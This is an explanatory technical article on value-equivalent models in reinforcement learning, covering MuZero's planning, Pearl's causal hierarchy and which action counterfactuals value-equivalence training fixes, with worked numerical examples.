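# Value-equivalent learned models and the action counterfactuals they must get right

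## Planning with a model that predicts only reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to get more reward. Some agents learn only which actions have led to high reward in which situations. Others also learn a model that stands in for the environment, and use it to plan, which means working out where an action would lead before taking it.

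Most learned models predict what the agent would observe next, such as the next frame of a video game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a model that predicts only three quantities: the reward an action brings, the total reward that lies further ahead (the value), and the action that a careful search would choose (the policy). MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as one of the main links between planning and value learning.

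A model that predicts only reward, value and policy can be wrong about nearly everything the agent would see and still be right about value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this a "task-relevant misspecification". But a planner needs the model to predict what would follow from each action the agent might take. Whether a deliberately incomplete model predicts this correctly depends on exactly what it is trained to match.

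### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward with mean $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

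Take a machine that is either working or worn. Each day its owner either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run | 4 | Working or worn, probability ½ each |
| Working | Repair | 0 | Working |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Working |

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. Let $\gamma$ be ½ here, which is far below the 0.997 that MuZero used on Atari but keeps the numbers small. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

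$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \,\middle|\, \text{start in } s \text{ and follow } \pi\right]$$

where $R_1$ is the first reward, $R_2$ the second, and so on.

Suppose the owner always runs the machine. A worn machine then yields a reward of 1 every day forever, so its value is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A working machine yields 4 today and is equally likely to be working or worn tomorrow, so its value $v$ satisfies $v = 4 + ½(½v + ½·2)$, which gives $v = 6$.

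An action value is the value of taking some action now and following the policy afterwards. Repairing a worn machine once and then going back to always running it is a one-off deviation, worth 0 + ½·6 = 3, compared with 2 for running it. If the owner instead makes a lasting change and repairs the machine every time it wears out, the value is 3.2 from the worn state and 6.4 from the working state, because each later breakdown also loses less value. A model can be right about one kind of change and wrong about the other.

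The standard tool for computing values is the Bellman operator. It takes any guess $v$ about the value of each state and returns a new guess, made of the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of $v$ at the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\; S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

If the owner always runs the machine and the starting guess is zero everywhere, the first application gives 4 for working and 1 for worn. The second gives 5.25 and 1.5, the third gives about 5.69 and 1.75, and the values approach 6 and 2. For any policy and any starting guess, the same process converges to that policy's value function.

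The updates use only the reward function $r$ and the transition rule $p$, so *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as that pair. An agent that does not know the true pair carries out the same updates with a learned pair, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$.

### MuZero's three functions and its search

MuZero has no table of states like the one for the machine. Its model consists of three neural networks.

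The representation function $h$ turns the agent's past observations into an array of numbers, the hidden state $s^0$. On Atari its input is the last 32 screen frames and the 32 actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, where $k$ counts imagined steps. The prediction function $f$ takes any hidden state and returns a policy and a value, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$. Only $h$ takes observations as input, and the model computes every imagined future from $s^0$ by applying $g$ and $f$ repeatedly.

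Before a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root of the tree is the hidden state for the present situation, and each edge is an action. The search proceeds in rounds, or simulations, and each simulation begins with a walk down from the root through nodes that are already there. At every node $z$ on the way the search follows the action with the highest score

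$$Q(z,a) + c\cdot P(z,a)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$Q(z,a)$ is the average return the search has found so far for that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N(z,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $P(z,a)$ is the probability the prediction function assigned to it. The factor $c$ stays between 1.25 and 1.3 in searches of the size MuZero runs. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, call $P$ the policy prior to distinguish it from the behaviour policy, which MuZero follows after searching to act and collect data. The score favours actions with a high prior in early simulations, and the prior's influence fades as visits to an action accumulate.

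Eventually the walk reaches an action that the search has not yet tried at that node. The search then calls $g$ once to get a reward and a new hidden state, and $f$ once to get a policy and a value for that state. It adds the discounted rewards predicted along the path to the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update the average $Q$ of each edge on the path. On the worn machine, with accurate predictions and an owner who otherwise always runs it, the path "repair, run" would return 0 + ½·4 + ¼·4 = 3. The last 4 is the average value of the two states that could follow, working (6) and worn (2).

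Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. When the search ends, the agent samples its real move, giving higher probability to actions that the search visited more often at the root.

The training data come from the agent's own recorded play. The dynamics function is applied to the sequence of actions the agent actually took, for five steps in the original experiments. Training adjusts all three networks together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies fit their targets. Which predictions can be trusted depends a good deal on the exact loss function.

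### Branches of the tree as action counterfactuals

Each path in the tree gives an action counterfactual, a prediction of what would follow if the agent took those actions from the current state, whether or not it goes on to take them. Schrittwieser and colleagues call these actions and trajectories hypothetical, and most of them remain so, since the agent runs 800 simulations to choose a single move.

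For an environment without randomness, He and colleagues compare the true return of a sequence of actions with the return that the model predicts for it. For $n$ actions the two returns are

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat G = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} \hat r_n$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the rewards the environment would really give and $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n$ the rewards that come out of the dynamics function. The gap between the two sums is the model's error on that action counterfactual. If the environment is random, the true answer is an average over what might happen. MuZero's search also adds the predicted value at the end of the path, so an answer can go wrong in the rewards along the way or in the value at the end.

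Nothing checks these answers during the search. MuZero consults the environment about legal moves only at the root, so deeper in the tree the search may try an illegal move or continue past the end of the game. Training provides a target for play past the end, because it treats a finished game as a state that repeats forever, but it provides none for illegal moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues see no difficulty in this, since the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. That gives illegal moves a low policy prior, which keeps the search away from them most of the time but does not make the predicted rewards and values on those branches meaningful.

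The hidden states along a branch need not correspond to anything a person could observe, because MuZero's training never compares them with the true state of the environment or with the next observation. In the machine example, choosing "run" on a working machine may leave it working or worn, but MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic and returns only one hidden state. The correct value for that hidden state is 4, which is neither the value of a working machine nor that of a worn one.

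To make the hidden states visible, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained agents with an added decoder network that reconstructed the observation from the hidden state. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder reconstructed board positions well for a few imagined steps, but they were blurry by the twentieth. Its Atari frames were worse, especially for small moving objects, and in Breakout it failed to draw the ball even before the first imagined step. The agents with a decoder still played about as well as those without one, averaging 359 points against 383 in Breakout and 4,529 against 3,733 in Ms. Pacman.

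An agent with that Breakout score presumably tracks the ball, and the decoder may omit it because a few missing pixels add little to an error measured over the whole frame. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information. However, these experiments probably overstate how much visual detail an ordinary MuZero's hidden states preserve, because the training loss included the decoder's error, which pushed the networks to keep that detail.

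### Three senses of "counterfactual"

Grimm and colleagues open their 2020 paper by observing that general agents arguably need a model that allows "fast re-planning and counterfactual reasoning". *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) begins in much the same way. Neither opening specifies which of the several kinds of counterfactual is meant.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort causal questions into three layers, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining. For actions, seeing is conditional prediction, written $P(y\mid a)$, which describes what happened on average in the recorded cases where the agent took action $a$. Doing is interventional prediction, written $P(y\mid do(a))$, which describes what happens when someone sets the action from outside, independently of whatever would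 normally have led the agent to choose it. An example is "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" Imagining is the hindsight counterfactual, which describes what would have happened on one particular past occasion had the agent acted differently, given what did happen. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a question of this kind.

Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* uses a sprinkler to illustrate the difference between seeing and doing. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but a person who turns it on can infer neither from the fact that it is running. Conditional and interventional predictions differ in this way, which is called confounding, when something influenced both the action and the outcome.

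The gap between doing and imagining is less familiar, and it would remain even if the agent had a perfect transition model. Two worlds illustrate it, each with a fair coin that the agent never sees. In the plain world, the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the agent does. In the reversing world, the same reward rule applies, but action 1 turns the coin over first, while action 0 leaves it alone.

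| Hidden coin | Reward for action 0, both worlds | Reward for action 1, plain world | Reward for action 1, reversing world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both worlds each action brings the reward with probability ½. A perfect model of rewards and transitions contains only those probabilities, so it is the same for both worlds. An agent that chose its actions without seeing the coin could experiment forever and never find out which world it was in. But if it took action 0 and received the reward, action 1 would certainly have brought the reward too in the plain world, and certainly would not have in the reversing world.

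These two worlds are the ends of a range. Let $q$ be the probability that both actions would be rewarded under the same hidden circumstances. Each action is rewarded half the time, so $q$ can be anywhere from 0 to ½. Given that action 0 was rewarded, the probability that action 1 would have been rewarded too is $q$/½ = $2q$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The plain world has $q$ = ½, the reversing world has $q$ = 0, and a world with a separate coin for each action has $q$ = ¼.

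*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives the general form of this result. Infinitely many mechanisms can generally produce the same transition probabilities, and the choice among them changes the answers to hindsight questions but not to interventional ones. Pearl makes the stronger claim that hindsight quantities are undefined in a model made only of probabilities. Defining them requires equations that specify how the outcome depends on the hidden source of randomness.

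Extra evidence can sometimes narrow the range. The blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* discusses a randomised drug trial that fits two models equally well, one of which has the drug affecting no individual patient. A separate survey could rule out that model if it found that patients who chose for themselves all survived, whether or not they took the drug, as if each had known which choice was safe. In the coin worlds, the equivalent would be records of a player who could see the coin and always won, which is possible only in the reversing world. But a transition model does not contain this kind of evidence.

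A planner does not need hindsight because it chooses among actions that the agent has not yet taken. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) similarly describes interventional questions as typically prospective and counterfactual ones as retrospective. Bareinboim and colleagues also place reinforcement learning on the interventional layer of Pearl's hierarchy. It would also be unfair to fault MuZero's model for failing at questions that even a perfect transition model cannot answer. From here on, "action counterfactual" therefore means an interventional prediction.

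### Which action counterfactuals does training fix?

Training makes the model agree with the environment on certain quantities, such as particular rewards or particular values under particular policies. Value equivalence, for example, requires agreement on chosen Bellman updates. In general, many models meet such a requirement, including the true environment.

An action counterfactual gives the expected rewards and expected later value from a state $s$ under a sequence of actions, $do(a_1, \dots, a_k)$. If every model that meets the requirement gives the same values, then training fixes the counterfactual, and fixes it correctly because the environment itself is one of those models. If two of the models disagree, the requirement doesn't determine the answer, and a trained network's output will depend on its architecture, its starting weights and how it generalises. The questions are then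 which action counterfactuals training fixes, and whether wrong answers to the others change what the agent does.

Both cases arise in the machine example. Suppose training checks only the values of always running the machine, which are 6 when it is working and 2 when it is worn. These values don't depend on what repairs do, so a model can meet the requirement and still be wrong about repairs. In one such model, repairs fail and a worn machine stays worn. The model values a one-off repair of a worn machine at 0 + ½·2 = 1 instead of 3, so an owner who plans with it never repairs the machine and gets 2 from the worn state instead of the 3.2 he could have had. Another such model is correct except that repairing a working machine gives a reward of 2 instead of 0. It values a needless one-off repair at 5 instead of 3. This error is also large, but the owner still makes the right choice and runs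 the working machine, because running it is worth 6.

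## Value equivalence for a chosen set of policies and functions

Training that checks only the values of always running the machine leaves a model free to be wrong about repairs. In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues give a general way to state what training checks. Choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, each of which assigns a number to every state. A model $\tilde m = (\tilde r, \tilde p)$ is value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ if

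$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V,$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator computed with the model's rewards and transitions. The functions may be value functions, such as 6 for a working machine and 2 for a worn one, but they don't have to be. A function that assigns 1 to a worn machine and 0 to a working one is just as good.

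### What the definition requires of each action

A Bellman update is an average over actions. For a single action $a$ in state $s$, let

$$B_v(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

be its one-step value, the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of $v$ at the next state. The update for a policy is then $\mathcal T_\pi[v](s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, B_v(s,a)$. A deterministic policy puts all its weight on one action, so in each state the requirement shrinks to $\tilde B_v(s,a) = B_v(s,a)$ for the action that the policy takes there. No other action appears in the equation.

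This one-step value is an action counterfactual: what the agent would get if it took $a$ now and then collected $v$ at the next state. A deterministic policy in $\Pi$ therefore requires the model to get this value right for the action the policy chooses, for each function in $\mathcal V$. That policy allows the model to assign any reward and any next state to other actions.

Even for the policy's own action, the requirement fixes only the sum of the reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only the policy of always running the machine, and $\mathcal V$ contains only that policy's value function. For running a working machine, the sum must then be 4 + ½·4 = 6. A model in which running a working machine gives a reward of 5 and always wears it out also satisfies the requirement, since 5 + ½·2 = 6, even though its reward and transition are both wrong.

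A policy that chooses at random constrains the model less, even about actions it takes often. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and their true one-step values are 1 and 0. The correct update is 0.5, but a model that swaps the two values also gives 0.5. This model is value equivalent for the policy, yet a planner that used it would always pick the worse action. If the model completely swaps the two actions' rewards and transitions, the mistake will remain undetected even with more functions, because the average stays the same for every function.

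The averaging discards the record of which action the agent took, which training data usually contain. A loss that compares the model with the data separately for each action would detect the swap. In the definition's terms, such a loss has a larger $\Pi$, with a policy for each action.

### Right about the average, wrong about the destination

Having too few functions in $\mathcal V$ causes a different kind of error. Suppose the only function in $\mathcal V$ assigns 1, 2 and 3 to three states. In the environment, an action always leads to the second state. In the model, it leads to the first or the third, with probability ½ each, and the reward is correct. The expected next value is 2 in both cases, so the model passes the value-equivalence test. If we add a function that assigns 1 to the second state and 0 to the other two, its expected next value is 1 in the environment and 0 in the model,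 so the model fails the test.

If the agent only ever uses the values 1, 2 and 3, the model's mistake about the destination doesn't matter. But values change as an agent learns. If the agent finds a better way to act in the third state and that state's value rises from 3 to 5, the action still leads to a state worth 2, but the model now predicts an average of 3.

The same mistake can make a prediction about two actions in a row wrong. To evaluate $a$ followed by $b$, a planner replaces $v$ with the one-step value of $b$ at each possible next state. Suppose that $b$ has one-step values of 0, 2 and 0 in the three states, and that the model has all three right. After $a$, the value of $b$ is 2 in the environment, but the model predicts 0. The model is wrong about the pair even though it is right about each action alone, because $\mathcal V$ did not include the function needed for the pair.

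### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Let $\mathcal M$ be the class of models that an agent can represent, and let $\mathcal M(\Pi, \mathcal V)$ be the subset of those models that are value equivalent to the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove four properties of this subset.

- Property 1: a smaller class $\mathcal M$ never contains more value-equivalent models.
- Property 2: when $\Pi$ contains every policy and $\mathcal V$ every function, the set holds either the true environment or nothing.
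- Property 3: adding policies or functions never lets in a new model, since a model must still meet all the old requirements.
- Property 4: if the class contains the true environment, so does the set, whatever $\Pi$ and $\mathcal V$ are.

Only the true model matches the environment's updates for every policy and every function. Matching on the function that is zero everywhere requires the model's rewards to be correct. Once the rewards are correct, matching on a function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere requires the probability of moving to that state to be correct too. Proper value equivalence compares the values of whole policies instead of single updates, and Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that several models can satisfy it even when it covers every policy.

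The set of value-equivalent models can be empty. The environment is always equivalent to itself, but the agent's model class may not include it. This is usual for a network of limited size, and Grimm and colleagues warn that in general no model in the class will meet every requirement exactly.

For action counterfactuals, Property 3 means that adding policies or functions can force an answer that was arbitrary, while an answer that is already forced stays forced. The property does not specify how many to add.

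### How few policies and functions are enough

Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper shows that a model that gives the right updates for a small set of policies often gives the right updates for a much larger set. Because an update is a weighted sum over actions, the model is also right for any policy built by combining those in the small set, with weights that may differ from state to state. Grimm and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the pointwise span.

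"Always run" and "always repair" are enough to build every policy for the machine. For example, "repair only when worn" follows "always repair" when the machine is worn and "always run" when it is not. In general, a set $\Pi$ is enough to build every policy if, for every state and action, some policy in $\Pi$ is certain to take that action in that state. A set containing, for each action, a policy that always takes it meets this condition. A world with 68 states and four actions has $4^{68}$ deterministic policies, or nearly $10^{41}$, and four of them are enough to build the others.

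The weights can be negative, so policies that choose at random can also separate the actions if they choose them in different proportions. In the earlier example with actions worth 1 and 0, we can add a policy that picks the better action 60% of the time. Its correct update is 0.6, but the model with the actions swapped gives 0.4.

A similar result holds for functions, but Grimm and colleagues (2020) state it too broadly. They claim that value equivalence extends from the functions in $\mathcal V$ to all their linear combinations, which is true if the model's rewards are already correct but can fail if the model also learns rewards. The model in which running a working machine earns a reward of 5 and always wears it out gives the same update as the environment for the function (6, 2), where the working state is written first. Doubling the function to (12, 4) gives an update of 4 + ½·8 = 8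 in the environment but 5 + ½·4 = 7 in the model. The model also matches the environment for (7, 3), so a model can be correct for two functions whose linear combinations include every function of two states and still be wrong for some of those combinations.

*Approximate Value Equivalence*, a 2022 follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and Singh, restates the result for combinations whose weights sum to 1, and in that form it also holds for learned rewards. Adding the zero function to $\mathcal V$ also solves the problem, because it forces the rewards to be right.

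The follow-up also deals with updates that are only approximately correct. If the model's updates are off by at most $\epsilon$ for the functions in $\mathcal V$, they are off by at most $c\,\epsilon$ for a combination whose weights have absolute values adding up to $c$. The same bound applies to combinations of policies, where $c$ can be large. Suppose one policy takes the better of two actions 51% of the time and another takes it 49% of the time. Recovering the better action alone requires multiplying the first policy by 25.5 and subtracting 24.5 times the second, so an error of 0.01 in each update can become an error of 0.5 in the value of the action. The two policies determine both actions in theory, but with any noise in training they barely constrain the difference between them.

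If an agent can represent only some value functions, its model has to meet even fewer requirements. Suppose the agent sorts states into clusters and gives every state in a cluster the same value. If the model's rewards are right, it then only needs to be value equivalent for a set of functions that each mark one cluster. The model can be wrong about which state in a cluster comes next without changing the agent's planning.

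### Counting what remains free

Proposition 2 puts a number on the remaining freedom. Assume that the rewards are known and the model has to learn only the transitions. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the table of transition probabilities has $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function supplies one equation per state. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the table can still vary is at most

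$$|\mathcal S|\,\bigl(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| - mk\bigr).$$

Each new function lowers the bound by $m|\mathcal S|$ dimensions, so the reduction is proportional to the number of policies, $m$. For the world with 68 states and four actions, the transition table starts with 18,496 entries and the bound falls as follows.

| Policies | With 34 functions | With 68 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,184 | 13,872 |
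| 2 | 13,872 | 9,248 |
| 4 | 9,248 | 0 |

With 68 states, at most 68 functions can be linearly independent, and any further function is a linear combination of those. A single policy therefore leaves three quarters of the table free, however many functions are used with it. If the policy is deterministic, the free entries are those for the three actions it doesn't take in each state. Grimm and colleagues also conclude that with fewer policies than actions, one cannot learn the effect of all the actions "no matter how big $\mathcal V$ is".

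The bound slightly overstates the freedom because it ignores the constraint that the probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. More seriously, the count is right only if, in every state, none of the policies is a weighted combination of the others, but the paper's definition of independence requires this in just one state. In the machine example, "always run" and "repair only when worn" are independent by the paper's definition, since they differ in the worn state. With two independent functions, the formula gives 2·(4 − 4) = 0, which would mean that nothing in the model is free. But neither policy ever repairs a working machine, so the model's predictions for that case can be arbitrarily wrong.

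The policies therefore need to distinguish every action in every state. If they all run the machine when it is working, thousands of them would leave the model's predictions about a needless repair unconstrained, just as one would.

### When a long plan comes out right

Predictions about several actions need functions that stay inside the chosen set as planning proceeds. Proposition 4 of the 2020 paper applies to a family of functions that is closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating any member under any policy gives another member. If $\mathcal V$ spans this family, $\Pi$ covers all policies, and planning starts from a guess in the family, then any value-equivalent model gives the same solution as the true environment.

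The closed family can be much smaller than the set of all functions. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, here called home, left and right. From left or right, every action leads back home. From home, the action determines the chances of staying home, going left and going right. Each arrival at home gives a reward of 1. Any function that assigns left and right the same value still does so after a Bellman update, because both states lead home with the same reward.

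If its rewards are correct, a model of this world needs only the right chance of staying home for each action and the right return from the two side states to give the correct value for action sequences of any length, from any starting guess in the family. It can still be completely wrong about whether an action leads left or right, and no amount of planning within that family will reveal the error.

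### Fitting values and fitting transitions

The standard way to learn a transition model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. If the model class contains the true environment and there is enough data, maximum likelihood recovers that environment, which is value equivalent for every choice of policies and functions. If the class is too small to contain the true environment, the maximum-likelihood model may fail to be value equivalent even when the class contains a model that is (Proposition 3).

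The three-state world makes the reason plain. Suppose the agent can represent the chances of going home, left and right only in the form

$$\left(\tfrac{1-\theta}{2},\; \theta,\; \tfrac{1-\theta}{2}\right),$$

with one adjustable number $\theta$ for each action, and suppose an action's true chances are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Maximum likelihood sets $\theta$ to the true chance of going left, which gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The chance of staying home is the only one that affects value, and it is now wrong. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has the chance of staying home exactly right. Likelihood rules this model out completely, because it assigns probability zero to a move that happens 40% of the time.

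Grimm and colleagues also work through a case where no model in the class is exactly right. Action $a$ has true chances (0.6, 0.4, 0) and action $b$ has (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The formula cannot express a chance of staying home above 0.5, so a model chosen for value equivalence can only use the nearest number the formula allows.

| | Chance that $a$ stays home | Chance that $b$ stays home | Action the planner picks |
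|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3 | 0.4 | $b$ |
| Value-equivalent model | 0.5 | 0.4 | $a$ |

With the discount factor of ½ from the machine example, always choosing $a$ at home is worth about 1.33 and always choosing $b$ about 1.08. The agent loses that difference by using the likelihood model, even though that model is more accurate about how often $a$ leads left.

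The value-equivalent model ranks the actions correctly here partly because of the numbers chosen. If the true probability of staying home under $b$ were 0.55, the best fit for both actions would be 0.5, and the planner could not rank one above the other.

### The 2020 experiments

Grimm and colleagues compared the two methods on three small tasks to see whether the advantage appears in practice. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle left or right, or keeps it still, to intercept a falling ball. In Four Rooms, it walks through a grid of 68 states towards a corner that gives a reward, and each move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time. In Cart-pole, it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and five continuous numbers describe the state.

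In every experiment, an agent choosing actions uniformly at random collected a million transitions. The researchers fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another by value equivalence, used a planner to derive a policy from each, and measured each policy's performance in the real task. In the two grid tasks, both models used the same reward estimates, so only their transitions differed. For $\Pi$, the researchers used one policy per action, which covers all policies by Proposition 1.

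The experiments limited the models' capacity by limiting the rank of their transition matrices. In a matrix of rank $k$, every state's next-state probabilities are combinations of the same $k$ basic distributions. In Catch, the rank ranged up to about 250, the number of states. In Cart-pole, the models were neural networks, and each layer's weights had the same kind of limit.

In some runs of Catch and Four Rooms, $\mathcal V$ held the true value functions of up to about 40 randomly generated deterministic policies. In other runs, it held functions of the kind the agent could represent, which were markers for clusters of states in the grid tasks and small random neural networks in Cart-pole. A fixed set of random networks had to be large to work well, so the researchers drew five new ones at every training step.

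With true value functions, the value-equivalent models did better in every setting, and the gap was widest when capacity was lowest. With functions from the agent's own range, they also usually did much better. The paper plots these results as curves averaged over 30 runs, with error bars of one standard deviation, and gives no table of scores.

Reviewers were divided over how much this shows. One NeurIPS reviewer of Grimm and colleagues called the experiments "fairly thin, more of a proof of concept", though acceptable in a paper whose main contribution was theory. Another thought the Cart-pole comparison unfair because the rival model minimised the squared error of the predicted next state. The reviewer expected this to cause a known failure, in which a network learns a trivial encoding that is easy to predict. That objection looks mistaken, because the network had to predict the five measured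 numbers and had no encoding of its own to simplify. It is fairer to complain that two of the three tasks were small enough for their states to be listed in a table.

A more important limit for action counterfactuals is that the experiments don't test what a model predicts about actions the chosen policies leave out. Random play tried every action about equally often, with an average of some 1,300 transitions per state-action pair in Catch and 3,700 in Four Rooms. The chosen policies also included one for each action, so every action was checked. The results therefore support value equivalence only as a way to use limited capacity.

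Grimm and colleagues found in 2022 that agents with limited capacity can do better by matching a few functions closely than by matching many roughly. A designer who adds functions to constrain more of the model's answers may get a model whose answers are all slightly wrong.

In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues place MuZero in this framework. They treat the action sequences sampled from its policy as the set $\Pi$, and the individual components of its value and policy predictions as the set $\mathcal V$. They conjecture that the two sets may be varied enough to nearly span what planning needs, and that this might explain why MuZero does better than similar systems. The conjecture depends on how varied the agent's play is, since a sequence it almost never tries adds very little to $\Pi$.

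Minimizing the training loss can also fail to produce a value-equivalent model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that value-aware losses as normally used, including MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model and value function. A trained model's answer can therefore be wrong even where exact value equivalence would guarantee a correct one.

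## Proper value equivalence: right about lasting policies, not single steps

Value equivalence compares a model with the environment after a single Bellman update. Planning usually takes many updates, and errors in single updates can cancel along the way. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues therefore compare the results of several updates in a row. A model is order-$k$ value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

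$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi^k v = \mathcal T_\pi^k v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal V,$$

where $\mathcal T_\pi^k$ means $k$ updates, all with the same policy $\pi$. The 2020 definition is the case $k = 1$.

### Right after two steps, wrong after one

A world with two states and one action shows how a model can be value equivalent at one order but not at another. The discount factor is ½. In the environment, the agent alternates between the states, earning 1 when it leaves state 1 and 0 when it leaves state 2. In the model, the agent never changes state, and each step earns ⅔ in state 1 and ⅓ in state 2. Starting from a guess of zero, the updates give these values for states 1 and 2.

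| Updates | Environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 and 0.5 | 1.17 and 0.58 |
| Limit | 1.33 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.67 |

In both the environment and the model, two steps return the agent to where it started, so the model agrees with the environment after any even number of updates, from any starting guess.

Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper generalises this. If updating any function in $\mathcal V$ gives another function in $\mathcal V$, and $K$ is a multiple of $k$, then every order-$k$ model is also an order-$K$ model, and in some environments the order-$K$ class is strictly larger. Grimm and colleagues prove that it can be larger by using longer rings of states built like this one. When equivalence must hold for all policies and functions, order one admits only the true environment, but order two can also admit a model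 in which the agent stands still.

### Matching whole value functions

As $k$ grows, discounting wipes out the influence of the starting guess, and the updates converge to the policy's value function. The set $\mathcal V$ then no longer matters, and only the policies remain to be chosen:

$$\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde m \in \mathcal M : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi\}.$$

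Grimm and colleagues call a model proper value equivalent if it gives the right value, in every state, to each policy in $\Pi$. A policy takes the same action, or the same mixture of actions, whenever a state recurs, so the definition is about lasting ways of behaving.

Proposition 2 provides a test that doesn't require the model's value functions. A model belongs to $\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi)$ exactly when

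$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v_\pi = v_\pi \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

In words, one update with the model leaves the true value function unchanged. Repeating the update therefore leaves it unchanged too. Since repeated updates converge to the model's own value function, the two value functions must be equal. The same argument works with any fixed number of updates in place of one. This makes the definition usable as a training loss, and it underlies the link to MuZero that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also notes.

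The test applies each policy's update only to that policy's own value function. Order-one equivalence for the same policies and all their value functions is stricter because it applies every policy's update to every one of those functions, so the models that meet it form a subset of $\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi)$. These extra conditions will matter for one-off deviations.

### Features that don't affect value

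Proposition 3 is about parts of the state that don't affect reward. Suppose each state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. Then $\mathcal M^\infty(\Pi)$ is strictly larger than the order-one class for $\Pi$ and all functions. Grimm and colleagues prove this by building one model for each possible value of $y$. Each model keeps the true rewards and the true behaviour of $x$, but moves $y$ to that value at every step. They compare $y$ to the background of an image, and conclude that a model can give such features arbitrary dynamics without harming planning.

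The condition on $\Pi$ is strong, because a model that gives the right values for every policy that ignores an irrelevant feature can still give wrong values for a policy that responds to it. Suppose the machine has a light that is red or blue at random each day and affects nothing. A model in which the light is red every day from tomorrow on gives the right values for any owner who ignores the light. But another owner might run a working machine on red days, repair it on blue days, and always run a worn one. With the discount factor of ½, a working machine is actually worth 5.4 to him on a red day and 1.8 on a blue day, while the model gives 6 and 3.

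If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, the condition in Proposition 3 can hold only when no choice of action ever makes a difference. Otherwise some policy could take the better action on red days only, and red days would be worth more. The model can therefore get the light wrong because $\Pi$ leaves out policies that react to it. Leaving them out is harmless here because the model has the right rewards and dynamics for the machine itself, and its best policy is the true best policy.

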